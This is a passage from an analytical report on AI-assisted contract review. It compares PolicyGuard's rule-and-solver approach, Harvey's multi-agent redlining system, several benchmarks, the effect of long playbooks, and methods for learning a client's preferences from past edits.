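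This design has two weak points. The test passage checks that a rule catches a breach, but not that the rule doesn't flag acceptable clauses. The abandoned-baby problem also affects ¬M and ¬C. If the marking requirement is in a clause that the system failed to retrieve, the model will answer that there is none, and the system will raise a false alarm. The developers acknowledge that they have no way to represent a missing safeguard except through these questions.

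### The test on five agreements

The developers tested 95 guidelines from one company's playbook on five real agreements, which gave 475 decisions. The company's staff supplied or verified the right answers. The developers compared their method with direct prompting, in which the model received a guideline and the full agreement and answered whether the agreement complied. Both methods ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

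Direct prompting was right 75.8% of the time and PolicyGuard 93.4%. The correct answer was "compliant" in 86.5% of cases, so a reviewer who always gave that answer would be right more often than direct prompting without finding any problems.

F1 is a better measure here because it combines two things a client cares about. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are non-compliant, and recall is the share of non-compliant items that the reviewer flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

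F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. In the first agreement, 22 of the 95 decisions should have been "non-compliant". Direct prompting found about 18 of these but also raised about 18 false alarms, so its precision was 50%, its recall 81% and its F1 62. PolicyGuard found about 19 and raised about four false alarms, for an F1 of 85.

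Average F1 across all five agreements was 42.2 for direct prompting and 73.7 for PolicyGuard. The published precision and recall imply that direct prompting raised more than 90 false alarms and missed about 18 of the 64 real problems, while PolicyGuard raised about 20 false alarms and missed about 10 problems. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which saves lawyers a lot of time, but a company relying on the system alone would still have overlooked roughly one problem in six.

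Better prompts and searching didn't close the gap. GPT-4.1 scored between 42.4 and 42.9 with three prompts that asked it to reason step by step, two of them in the style of a lawyer. It scored 42.5 at best when given only the most relevant paragraphs.

The paper is inconsistent about how many decisions are labeled compliant. It gives the share as roughly 70%, but also reports that always answering "compliant" scores 86.5%, and the two figures should be equal. The higher figure is probably right. It implies 411 compliant decisions out of 475, and its breakdown by agreement leaves five non-compliant items in the fourth agreement, which matches a count given elsewhere in the paper. With so few non-compliant items, the results are also fragile. On the fourth agreement, PolicyGuard's accuracy was 94.4%, slightly below the 94.7% for always answering "compliant".

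### Whether the answer stays the same

A client also needs to know whether the agent will give the same answer each time it sees the same clause. If it doesn't, a supplier whose clause fails on Monday might succeed by sending it again on Tuesday, and the client can learn little from testing sample clauses about how the agent will treat them in use.

The developers measured this with pass^k, the chance that k runs chosen from a larger set are all correct. If a system gets a decision right in c of n runs, then

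pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The final score is the average over all decisions. A decision that comes out right in eight of ten runs scores 0.8 for k = 1 and 28/45, or about 0.62, for k = 2. For k = 10 it scores zero, because not all ten runs were right.

Direct prompting scored 76.1% for a single run but 69.1% when all ten runs had to be right, a drop of 7.0 points. PolicyGuard dropped only 1.3 points, from 93.4% to 92.1%. The runs varied even though the developers had set the model's temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero.

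Even direct prompting was fairly consistent. The model mostly got the same decisions right and the same ones wrong from run to run. If each run had instead given every decision an independent 76.1% chance of being right, only about 6.5% of decisions would have been right in all ten runs.

Most of PolicyGuard's remaining errors were also repeated ones. It gave the same answer in all ten runs for 97.0% of decisions and the right answer in all ten for 92.1%, so it was wrong every time on 4.9%, or about 23 decisions. These account for roughly three quarters of its errors, and running the system again would not reveal them.

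### Clearer wording or the solver

PolicyGuard changes both how the policy is worded and how the system reaches a decision. To separate the effects of these changes, the developers gave GPT-4.1 several versions of the policy and asked it to decide directly, without the formula.

| What the model worked from | Accuracy, one run | Right in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 76.1% | 69.1% |
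| Plain-language summary | 81.4% | 76.1% |
| Tightened rule | 82.0% | 77.2% |
| Original policy and tightened rule | 84.4% | 79.3% |
| Full PolicyGuard system | 93.4% | 92.1% |

Clearer wording raised accuracy by 8.3 points, and the rest of the system added another 9.0. Clearer wording helped less with consistency, as the drop between one run and ten was still 5.1 points with the best prompt.

The developers credit the solver with most of the improvement in consistency, but their experiment doesn't isolate the solver's effect. The full system also breaks each rule into small questions, retrieves clauses separately for each rule and repairs rules that fail their test. A fairer comparison would let the model answer the five questions and then combine the answers itself. A few lines of ordinary code could do the solver's job of evaluating a formula with five true-or-false values. It probably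 matters more that the model answers narrow questions and a fixed procedure combines the answers. Consistent with this, PolicyGuard did almost as well with Llama 3.3, a model that companies can run on their own computers, as with GPT-4.1 (an F1 of 73.2 against 73.7).

*Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) found that explicit conditions can help a good deal without a solver. In its test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite checked clauses from online terms of service against European Union rules on unfair terms. With only a policy prompt, the model caught 94.7% of the violations but also flagged about half of the lawful clauses on liability and scope of service. The researchers' system then learned a written playbook of 11 clauses, which the model applied itself. F1 for spotting unfair clauses rose from 79.6 to 86.4. The playbook corrected 46 errors and introduced nine new ones.

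Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, keep the small questions but replace the Boolean formula with ordinary program code. They point out that restricted formulas can't count occurrences, repeat a check for each part of a document or let one answer determine the next question. For the invented company's entry, the agent has to compare a cap in dollars with a year's fees from the order form, and code can do that arithmetic exactly. On four tasks, none of them contract review, their programs had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared. Programs running on cheap models came close to leading reasoning models in accuracy, and their verdicts changed far less often between runs.

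### Expert tuning and the choice of rivals

Lawyers could correct PolicyGuard's rules while its developers were building it, and the developers describe three cases. In the first, the model was asked whether information had to be marked "at the time of disclosure". It sometimes answered no for agreements that did require marking, so the developers removed the phrase. In the second, the model had answered every question correctly, but reviewers disagreed with the resulting flag, so the developers simplified the formula. In the third, the rule worked as written, but the lawyers decided that the clause needed no action in that agreement. They recorded an exception and left the rule unchanged because narrowing it might have hidden a real problem in a later contract.

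A lawyer can change one question without disturbing the other rules, which is a practical strength. But such revisions also complicate the comparison, because the developers don't report how many of the 95 rules people revised, or whether anyone looked at the five test agreements while revising them. If anyone did, the results on new agreements would probably be worse.

The prompting methods had no such help. They were zero-shot, meaning the model received no solved examples. The developers justify this by arguing that playbooks change too often for companies to label examples for every policy. But someone also has to rebuild and check PolicyGuard's rules when the playbook changes. A company willing to spend that time could use some of it to write a better prompt or supply a few examples.

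The comparison with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for working on files, suggests that a stronger rival system would narrow the gap. On 40 of the guidelines and four of the agreements, Cowork with Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.0% accuracy and an F1 of 65.4, while PolicyGuard with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 87.1% and 70.8. The difference in accuracy amounts to three or four decisions out of 160. PolicyGuard used the weaker model, but Cowork had the harder task, because it had to apply all 40 guidelines from one file, and long inputs sometimes reached its session limits.

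Anthropic has since released newer models, and nobody has repeated the test with them. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a Japanese benchmark, offers a little evidence about how they review contracts without written rules. Claude Opus 5.5 had to identify the risks a clause posed to the client, suggest negotiating points and redraft the clause. It covered 47.8% of the points that the researchers had taken from an official commentary. The model had to decide for itself which points mattered, so the result suggests that writing them down is still worthwhile, though it doesn't show how well the model would apply a playbook.

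All of PolicyGuard's results come from one company's playbook and one type of contract, the non-disclosure agreement. These agreements are short and repetitive compared with the software contracts in the invented example, where a sentence in an annex can undo the liability clause. PolicyGuard doesn't build a shared record of the parties, obligations and exceptions across a contract, so it may work less well on the software contracts.

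### The case for testable rules

Many practitioners want such rules even without a solver. In the Law Insider article on failed AI pilots, Electra Japonas recommends that each rule state what the AI should identify, what it should check and how it should act. For the invented company, that means finding the liability clause, checking whether the cap reaches 12 months' fees, and accepting or escalating the clause. Japonas thinks lawyers resist writing such rules because it exposes their judgment, and warns that if they don't, a vendor, the other side's lawyers or the AI will write them instead.

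Language models readily interpret words like "preferred" and "where appropriate", so Japonas's further claim that AI doesn't understand them is too strong. But the client can't tell in advance which interpretation the model will use. A testable rule states the interpretation, so a lawyer can disagree with it before the agent reviews any contracts.

But a solver applies a badly written rule as consistently as a good one. It would approve the $50,000 scheduling contract every time, even though the company's possible loss is far above the finance director's limit, because the rule fails the adequacy test for specifications. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that between 2004 and 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's system for deciding who could receive public benefits, and the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One rule denied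 health coverage to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised.

Errors like these should be easier to fix than a model's scattered mistakes, because correcting one rule corrects every later decision, but someone still has to notice the error and act on it. Colorado took about two years to correct the cancer rule, even after newspapers had reported the problem. Staff were reviewing the system's decisions, but Citron cites research showing that people tend to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Citron also warns that agencies may choose a simple policy because it is easier to program, even when a more nuanced one would be better. A company could make the same mistake by setting its cap in months of fees because that is easy to check.

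Testing a rule on past cases before using it would catch some of these errors. Another safeguard deals with the translation from words to formula, which a language model can easily get wrong. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) have a model propose several formulas and then look for two kinds. A sufficient formula is true only when the client's condition holds, but it may miss some cases where it does. A necessary formula is true whenever the condition holds, but it may also be true in other cases.

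The phrase "12 months' fees" shows how a client might use the pair of formulas. If the company uses the phrase to mean $500,000 from the first day, "the cap is a fixed sum of at least $500,000" is sufficient, and "the cap reaches $500,000 by the end of the first year" is necessary. The agent can accept a cap that satisfies the first formula and report one that fails the second as too low. A cap equal to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, with monthly payments, fails the first but satisfies the second, so the agent should ask a lawyer about it. Acar and Goldweber have machine-checked proofs that their method works, but for ordinary language it relies on a model to judge whether one statement follows from another. If the model wrongly judges that it does, the formula may not be safe to use.

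## Letting a model judge a contract against the playbook

PolicyGuard's solver can only combine the answers to questions that someone wrote in advance. A company can instead give a language model the playbook, the whole contract and some facts about the deal, and let the model decide how each rule applies. The rules are still in writing, but the model uses learned judgment to apply them. Suppose a clause caps everything the supplier owes "under this Agreement", and a definition twenty pages later makes the data protection annex part of the agreement. A model that reads the whole contract can work out that the cap covers data breaches, even though nobody wrote a question about that definition.

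*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple version of this design on early models. Each model received a playbook, some background and one of ten procurement contracts, and had to decide whether the contract met each standard and identify the text that settled the question. The answer key was the majority view of senior lawyers. The best version of GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.87 on the decisions, level with outsourced reviewers and just above junior lawyers at 0.86. It scored 0.69 at finding the relevant text, against the outsourcers' 0.77. Those models are long out of date, but the senior lawyers' agreement with one another, which was lower than that of the junior lawyers or the outsourcers, still matters because it means the answer key itself contained some judgment.

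### Harvey's two systems

Harvey's *How We Rebuilt Playbook Review as a Multi-Agent System* describes how the company replaced its old system, which ran a fixed sequence of prompts, in 2026. In the old system, one model call took a batch of rules and checked whether the contract matched the standard position for each. Rules that failed went to a second call, which looked for an acceptable fallback, and rules that failed again went to a third, which looked for refused terms. Another step searched for the supporting text, and a last call wrote a summary. To produce a redline, a separate call rewrote a single clause using the target position and the contract's defined terms, and ordinary software marked the differences.

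This approach was cheap to run, predictable and easy to debug, but too little information passed between calls, so findings from classifying a clause were lost by the time the system redrafted it. The redrafting call could edit or delete a clause but couldn't add a missing one or move a sentence to where it belonged. Because the system handled each rule separately, two rules could produce contradictory edits to the same sentence, which a lawyer then had to sort out.

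The order of the questions also looks risky. If the model first checks only for the standard position, it might pass a generous cap that also covers data breaches, and it would never check for refused terms. Harvey's software, according to the help page described earlier, looks for refused terms first, which avoids this problem.

Harvey first gave the whole job to one agent, which could search and edit the contract repeatedly until the contract satisfied the playbook. The company rated the quality excellent but found the speed unacceptable, so it divided the work. A lead agent now assigns each rule to a worker agent, and dozens of workers can run at once. Each worker reads its rule, searches the contract, follows references to exhibits, decides whether the contract complies and chooses which position to pursue. It then drafts the edits and writes a short memo explaining them.

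Every worker edits its own copy of the contract, and a program merges the copies much as software developers merge changes to shared code. The program applies edits to different passages automatically. When two rules require changes to the same text, the lead agent writes wording that satisfies both. The lead agent also checks the finished review as a whole.

Suppose the supplier's draft reads "Supplier's total liability shall not exceed six months' fees", and the invented company's playbook has a second rule that the supplier must pay the full cost of notifying customers after a data breach. One worker changes "six" to "twenty-four" and adds an exception for data breaches. Another adds an exception for notification costs. The lead agent can keep only the wider exception, because it already covers the narrower one. Harvey's old system would have produced two rewrites of the sentence.

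The single agent already did well, so dividing the work mainly saved time. The improvement in quality probably came from letting a model see the whole contract, try an edit and check the result. Other companies sell simpler versions of the design. Anthropic, for example, offers a tool that reads a playbook from a settings file, reviews a contract clause by clause and flags each clause green, yellow or red.

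### Applying the same rule to different deals

A playbook entry rarely determines the right redline by itself. The invented company's guidance is to ask for 24 months first and move towards 12 only if the supplier refuses. In the first round, a good agent proposes 24. If the supplier has already struck that out twice, the agent should offer 12, because proposing 24 again would waste a round. The rule and the supplier's clause may be identical in both cases, so the agent needs the negotiation history to know which number to propose.

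It also matters who wrote the draft. If it began as the company's own template, any change the supplier made to the liability clause deserves an explanation. But if the supplier wrote the draft, an agent that redlined every departure from the playbook's wording would annoy the supplier without protecting the company.

Lawyers also prefer the smallest edit that achieves the result, because opposing counsel will examine every change. Replacing "six" with "twenty-four" gives the company the same cap as a newly written clause, and the supplier's lawyer can check it in seconds. Harvey reports that general-purpose models and agents tend to rewrite too much.

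Much of the context still has to come from the client. The user tells Harvey's agents which party they represent, whose template the contract uses and how strict to be, and can add instructions specific to the deal or attach precedents for them to consult. So the agents use judgment to apply written instructions, and if the user doesn't say how strict to be, they have to guess.

Judgment also has limits when rules conflict. The lead agent can combine two exceptions when one sentence can satisfy both rules. But no wording can settle the conflict between the lawyers, who want to ask for 24 months, and the purchasing managers, who want speed. Harvey recognises that people should make some decisions and that a good system escalates these with its reasoning, but its published results don't measure how reliably the agents do this.

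### Harvey's results

| Measure | Fixed sequence of prompts | Lead agent with workers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification | 59% | 77% |
| Redline score | 53% | 87% |
| Average time per review | 2.6 minutes | 3.8 minutes |

The extra time hardly matters. Junior lawyers in Martin and colleagues' study took 56 minutes per contract.

The quality scores come from a private test set, which Harvey built with its own legal team because no public test covered the whole job. The set pairs contracts of several types with playbooks and covers hundreds of provisions. Outsiders can't check how hard the contracts are or how closely they resemble the ones they handle themselves. For each redline, lawyers listed what a competent colleague's edit would contain, in substance and in style. Three language models then scored the redline separately against that list, and Harvey combined their votes.

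Models can grade too generously. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. A model acting as judge put the success rate at 65.7%, while a program that checked the same thing put it at 21.3%. Some of those instructions concerned exact counts of characters or sentences, which models are poor at checking, so the error is probably smaller for legal points. Harvey's three graders may also make the same mistakes, which a vote wouldn't correct. The 34-point improvement is more trustworthy than the 87%, because the same method presumably graded both systems.

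At 77% accuracy, the new system still misclassifies nearly a quarter of the risks. How serious this is depends on the types of error, which Harvey doesn't report. Marking a standard clause as a fallback wastes a minute of a lawyer's time, but passing a term the company refuses to accept could leave it unprotected. The redline score is higher than the classification score, perhaps because an edit can earn partial credit for meeting most of the items on a lawyer's list, while a label is either right or wrong.

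Some of the gain may also come from better models rather than the new design. The rebuilt system uses whichever model did best at each phase of the review, and Harvey doesn't say whether the old system ran on the same models.

Two other vendors, Ivo and LegalOn, each designed the test its own product did well in, so their figures are limited evidence. Ivo, which sells contract review software, found that its product scored about as well as a human lawyer and took under three minutes per contract, compared with the lawyer's 32. In LegalOn's *the contract review benchmark 2026* (2026), a language model preferred LegalOn's reviews to those of general-purpose models. Crosby and micro1's *RedlineBench* follows software contracts through several rounds of negotiation, which the other tests largely leave out, and compares the models with redlines written by lawyers.

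### Reviewing without the client's priorities

The agents described so far start from a playbook. *XLaw-JP-27B* gives some idea of how well a strong model does without one. In its test, Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.8% of the review points that an official commentary raised about Japanese model contracts, though the meaning of that figure depends on how the test worked.

The test has 189 items from twelve government model contracts. For each item, Opus acted as lawyer for a start-up and received one clause and part of a scenario. Opus had condensed the official commentary into a checklist of three to six points per clause, and then graded its own answers. The paper warns that this may have inflated Opus's score.

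Other features of the test push the score down. Answers got no credit for sound points that the commentary didn't mention, so the test measures agreement with one set of experts, not the quality of the advice. Opus also saw only a single clause, while Harvey's agents can search the whole contract.

Some clauses already protected the client. In one, a trademark licensee needs the owner's consent before using the mark on similar goods. A busy lawyer might reasonably have left this clause alone, but the checklist required the reviewer to explain that it demands consent because misuse by the licensee could let anyone apply to cancel the registration. Opus made that point and the other two on the checklist. The smaller model that the paper introduces gave general advice about royalties and quality control, and covered only one of the three points.

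According to *XLaw-JP-27B*, the checklists emphasise consequences that matter particularly to start-ups, such as how a clause would affect a later sale of the company or a stock market listing. Opus had information that its client was a start-up, but it had no list of the consequences that the client's advisers would put first.

In a companion task, the models wrote whole contracts from a term sheet, which lists the terms the parties want, and were scored on whether the contract carried out each row of the sheet. Opus scored 97.8% on drafting and 47.5% on the review items from the same half of the contracts. The paper's own model scored 82.9% and 24.0%. Drafting from a list is easier, the drafting test had only six contracts, and Opus was again the grader, but a gap this large suggests that models are much better at carrying out wishes a client has stated than at guessing which wishes an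 expert would raise. A start-up could state such a wish in one line of its playbook: "We may sell the company within three years, so flag anything that would need the other side's consent." The experiment didn't test how much such lines would help.

### Differences between clauses

An average score can also hide serious weaknesses. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 41 kinds of clause in 102 commercial contracts. The models had to copy out the relevant sentences or answer that there were none. GPT-4.1 mini had the best overall F1, at 0.64. It scored around 0.9 on easy items such as the governing law and the names of the parties, but close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal.

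For the invented company, uncapped liability is about the worst category for an agent to get wrong. The category includes contracts that cap most claims but not those for a particular kind of breach, such as a breach of confidentiality. The company's non-negotiable term is an exception of this type, so an agent that can't recognise such exceptions can't reliably notice when a contract lacks the one the company requires.

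However, a model got no credit for finding the right clause unless it copied the whole passage that the annotators had marked. This probably lowered scores most on long clauses, and liability clauses are often long, so a score near zero doesn't mean that the model found nothing relevant. The models date from 2025, and current ones should do better. But a client choosing an agent would still learn more from testing it on ten liability clauses with known answers than from an average score over 41 categories.

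### Long playbooks

PolicyGuard's playbook had 95 guidelines. Suppose a model applies each of 95 rules correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all of them right for one contract is

0.99^95 ≈ 0.38

So about 62% of reviews would contain at least one mistake, although the average review would contain slightly less than one. To apply the whole playbook without error in 95% of reviews, the model would need to be about 99.95% accurate on each rule.

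If errors clustered in a few difficult contracts, the model would review more contracts without error. In the extreme case, where it got either every rule in a contract right or every rule wrong, 99% of reviews would have no errors. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found that failures were only weakly correlated when models had to satisfy many constraints together. Her constraints were not playbook rules, but her finding makes it fair to assume, as a first approximation, that errors are independent.

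Some rules are also harder to follow than others. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), the source of the comparison between a model judge and a program, also measured how often GPT-4o followed instructions given one at a time. The model always supplied a title when told to, but it produced a specified number of characters only 62% of the time. If a model applies each of 94 rules in a playbook correctly 99.9% of the time and one more rule correctly 62% of the time, the chance of a perfect review is 56%. Making that rule as reliable as the others would raise the chance to 91%, so it makes sense to look for the worst rules before improving the rest.

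These calculations assume that a model follows a rule equally accurately however many others it has to follow, which may not be true. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. At 500, the best models included 68%. According to Kutomanov's summary, some models stayed almost perfect up to a threshold and then deteriorated quickly, while others declined from the start. With 150 to 200 instructions, models broke the later ones noticeably more often than the early ones.

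Newer models do far better on that test. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reran it in May 2026 and found that GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on a 5,000-word list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words when the list reached about 750. But including a word is much simpler than applying a playbook rule, which requires a model to find the clause, interpret it and decide whether an exception applies.

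In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) used a somewhat more varied set of rules for a short essay, including ones on its length, number of paragraphs, exact last sentence, and words to include or avoid. The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 5. The last column, derived from Eliav's figures, shows the accuracy per rule that would produce them if errors were independent.

| Number of rules | Essays that obeyed every rule | Implied accuracy per rule |
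|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | – |

The implied accuracy falls as rules accumulate, even though most of the extra rules were easy and concerned single words. The other four models also obeyed all 80 rules in less than 2% of essays, if at all. Presenting the rules as a table, a list or prose made no difference, so a company probably can't fix an overlong playbook by reformatting it.

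Eighty rules isn't a general limit on the length of a playbook, because Eliav's rules all constrained the same short essay, where every required word takes up space, while most playbook rules concern different clauses. Arize's much better results measure the share of words included, not the share of reports with nothing missing, so a model that includes 99% of 5,000 words has still left out about 50.

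Harvey's design avoids this kind of overload by giving each worker a single rule, but the workers' accuracy rates still multiply. If 95 workers are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 38%, unless the lead agent catches some of the mistakes. Working on one rule at a time also doesn't make a vague rule clear. In the *PolicyGuard* experiment, GPT-4.1 received one guideline at a time when prompted directly, and it still raised more than 90 false alarms.

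### Reconciling Harvey's result with PolicyGuard's

Harvey's scores rose when it replaced a fixed procedure with a model's judgment, and PolicyGuard's rose after the opposite change.

The two systems do different jobs. PolicyGuard was tested on yes-or-no decisions about whether non-disclosure agreements complied with a policy. Harvey's largest gain was in redrafting, which that test didn't cover. A formula can show that a contract lacks an exception for data breaches, but it can't determine where the exception should go or how to word it so that the supplier will accept it.

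Their baselines were also weak in different ways. Harvey's old system split the review into disconnected steps, but the model had to answer a broad question at each one, such as whether the contract matched the standard position. Unlike PolicyGuard, the old system never broke a rule into narrow facts. Harvey's improvement is therefore evidence against hiding most of the contract and the deal from the model, but it is little evidence about whether rules should be precise. PolicyGuard's main baseline was GPT-4.1 answering in one pass, with no tools, no details of the deal and no second agent to check its work. Beating that baseline doesn't show that PolicyGuard would beat a team of agents on newer models.

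PolicyGuard's 93.4% accuracy is not comparable with Harvey's 77%, because the tasks were different. PolicyGuard chose between two labels, and always choosing the more common one would have been correct 86.5% of the time. Harvey's system sorted risks by level in several types of contract.

The Claude Cowork test described earlier is the closest thing to a direct comparison. In it, Opus 4.6 applied PolicyGuard's guidelines by its own judgment and came within about five F1 points of PolicyGuard. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, Cowork scored 52.6, about 18 points behind, so the better model closed about 70% of the gap without any change to the rules. Later models may have closed the rest, but Cowork didn't assign each rule to a separate worker as Harvey's design does, so even a rerun wouldn't show how that design compares.

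A company could also combine the two designs. For the invented company, ordinary code could check whether the cap reaches 12 months' fees, while an agent reads the annex and drafts the redline. To test whether the combination works better than either design alone, someone would have to run all three on the same contracts with the same playbook and score the labels separately from the redlines.

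## Learning a client's preferences from edits and past deals

PolicyGuard and Harvey's agents both apply written rules. If the invented company never wrote a playbook, or wrote one that doesn't mention payroll software, an agent can still learn from the company's past contracts and edits. It can retrieve similar decisions and imitate them, fit a model that predicts which of two clauses the company's lawyers would choose, or infer a written description of what the lawyers want and follow it.

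These methods differ in how many past decisions they need and in how easily a lawyer can find and correct something the agent has learned wrongly.

### Retrieving similar decisions

Retrieval needs the least preparation. Software turns each clause in the record into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a new clause arrives, the software computes its embedding, finds the old clauses with the closest embeddings, and gives them to the language model along with how the lawyers handled each one. If the supplier offers a cap of nine months' fees, and the lawyers raised four of the five most similar caps to 12 months, the model will probably propose 12.

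The model doesn't need retraining, so a decision from this morning can guide a review this afternoon. A lawyer who doubts a proposal can open the old contracts behind it and delete any that shouldn't count. But the search compares wording, and identical clauses can belong to very different deals. A cap of six months' fees would limit the company's recovery to $250,000 on its main software contract and $25,000 on the scheduling tool. Storing each contract's value and type with its clauses helps by letting the software search among comparable deals.

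### Scoring clauses from comparisons

Every redline also contains a comparison. The lawyer had the supplier's wording, replaced it, and so presumably preferred the replacement. The usual way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 1 higher, it is 73%, and if A scores 3 higher, it is 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the lawyers' actual choices most probable. If they chose a fixed cap over one based on fees already paid in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted scores will be about 1 apart.

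New contracts contain wording that nobody has compared, so developers train a model, called a reward model, to predict the score from the text. Developers also use reward models to train language models.

A single score handles non-negotiable terms badly. Suppose a simple reward model adds one point for each extra 12 months of cap and three points for keeping data breaches outside the cap. Draft A has a cap of 60 months' fees that covers data breaches. Draft B has a cap of 12 months' fees and leaves data breaches outside it. A gets four more points than B for the higher cap and three fewer for covering data breaches, so it scores one point higher overall, and the model predicts that the lawyers would choose it 73% of the time. But the company refuses any cap that covers data breaches, however high. A more flexible model could learn this, but only if the record contained enough pairs in which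 a supplier had offered something generous in exchange for including data breaches in the cap.

A reward model is also hard to correct. A lawyer who disagrees with a score can't open the model and find the mistake, and usually has to supply more comparisons and hope that they outweigh the old ones. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that each comparison records a choice but not the reason for it. A lawyer who replaced a long clause containing a six-month cap with a short one containing a 12-month cap may have cared about the cap, the length of the clause or both.

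### Inferring a description from edits

If the agent could put the lawyers' preferences into words, the lawyers could read and correct the description. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) tested a way to do this in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. A user asks an agent for text and edits the draft before using it. The researchers measured the user's effort by edit distance, the fewest tokens (words or parts of words) the user would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text.

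The agent had two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes, with 200 documents in each. GPT-4 played the user, with preferences that depended on where a document came from, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and questions and answers for film reviews. The agent was not told the preferences or the source of the document.

The researchers' method, CIPHER, keeps a list of past documents with a short description of what the user seemed to want for each. For a new document, it finds up to five similar ones, uses a language model to merge their descriptions into one, and writes a draft to match. If the user then changes a lot, CIPHER uses the model to infer a preference that would explain the changes, and saves it. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER saves the description it has just used, because the model would infer from a nearly untouched draft that the user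 had no preference.

The table shows the average number of tokens changed per document, which is the published total divided by 200. If a method had several versions, the table shows the best one.

| What the agent used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier rounds | 241 | 156 |
| One description for all documents | 290 | 123 |
| Similar past edits, as examples | 193 | 155 |
| Descriptions from similar documents (CIPHER) | 165 | 42 |
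| The user's true preference | 33 | 9 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Using a single description of preferences for all documents made the summaries worse than no learning, because it pushed the agent towards a style that was wrong for most summaries. A company that both buys and sells software would have the same problem with liability caps. It wants high caps as a customer and low ones as a supplier, so an agent that merged the company's preferences into one description could get both wrong.

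The bottom row gives the strongest support for writing instructions. An agent that received the true preference needed about a fifth as many corrections as CIPHER, which had up to 200 rounds to infer it. A real client could rarely state its preference so exactly, so this result shows written instructions at their best. But even an imperfect statement might be a better starting point than an empty record.

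CIPHER's descriptions were often wrong, too. In the version that did best on summaries, the description was closer to the true preference for that kind of document than to those for other kinds only 48% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In the version with the fewest email edits, the figure was 36%, compared with 25% by chance. An agent can evidently save its user much work while misunderstanding what the user wants, which is a reason for somebody to read the descriptions.

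### Edits by real people

Most of this evidence comes from a language model simulating a user. Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit 20 drafts, and the drafts from CIPHER needed about twice as many changes as those from an agent that was given the preference. But the researchers told these people which preferences to apply, so the test couldn't show whether CIPHER would learn people's own preferences.

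*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested a situation closer to ordinary use. Thirty people each revised ten summaries to suit either children or busy managers. The system learned nothing between summaries for some participants, received the five most recent edits as examples for others, and kept a running written list of preferences for the rest. The drafts moved measurably closer to people's final versions between the first summary and the tenth only when the system kept the written list.

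This is encouraging for written descriptions, but only eight people were in that group. They all seemed to cut sentences with little rephrasing, and some showed signs of fatigue, so Gröner and Chiou hesitate to call the method superior. When GPT-4o played the user in a similar experiment, both ways of learning beat the baseline after one edit and then stopped improving. GPT-4o also edited differently from people, with its revised summaries for children averaging 157 tokens, compared with 88 for theirs. A method that does well with a simulated lawyer may therefore do less well with a real one.

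Some of the descriptions were also too vague to help. The system correctly recorded that one user had "shortened the summary significantly", but not the lengths before and after, and its later summaries were no shorter. Similarly, a contract agent could apply "the lawyer raised the cap from six to 12 months' fees on a $500,000 contract", but not "the lawyer raised the cap".

Edit distance also matched people's opinions poorly. Participants rated each draft before revising it, and the correlation between the rating and the amount of editing was −0.32. The mismatch could be much worse in a contract. Changing "twelve" to "six" in the liability clause is a one-word edit that reduces the invented company's cover by $250,000, while rewriting a paragraph for style changes dozens of words and costs the company nothing. An agent minimising edits would put most of its effort into style.

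People who start from a draft may also settle for something acceptable instead of producing what they would have written themselves. Gröner and Chiou cite this criticism of Gao and colleagues' design. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) instead infers preferences from the user's own writing. For a company, the nearest equivalent is its own contract template, which records what its lawyers write when they aren't constrained by a supplier's draft.

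Language models may also struggle to describe a particular person. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) built a test from 50 famous people, using GPT-4 to judge which answers each would prefer. A small open model read examples of each person's choices and described the person's background and preferences. On a measure of shared words, its descriptions scored 0.23 against a good description of the right person and 0.22 against one of somebody else in the set. GPT-4's scored 0.29 and 0.26. The small model's descriptions would therefore fit almost anyone. Descriptions still helped once the researchers trained a model to use them, especially on questions where people disagreed, and they also helped with people the model hadn't seen in training.

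### Three ways to read an edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the CIPHER study, trains the model itself on past edits, whereas CIPHER changed only the model's instructions. The newer paper starts from the observation that a single edit contains several kinds of feedback.

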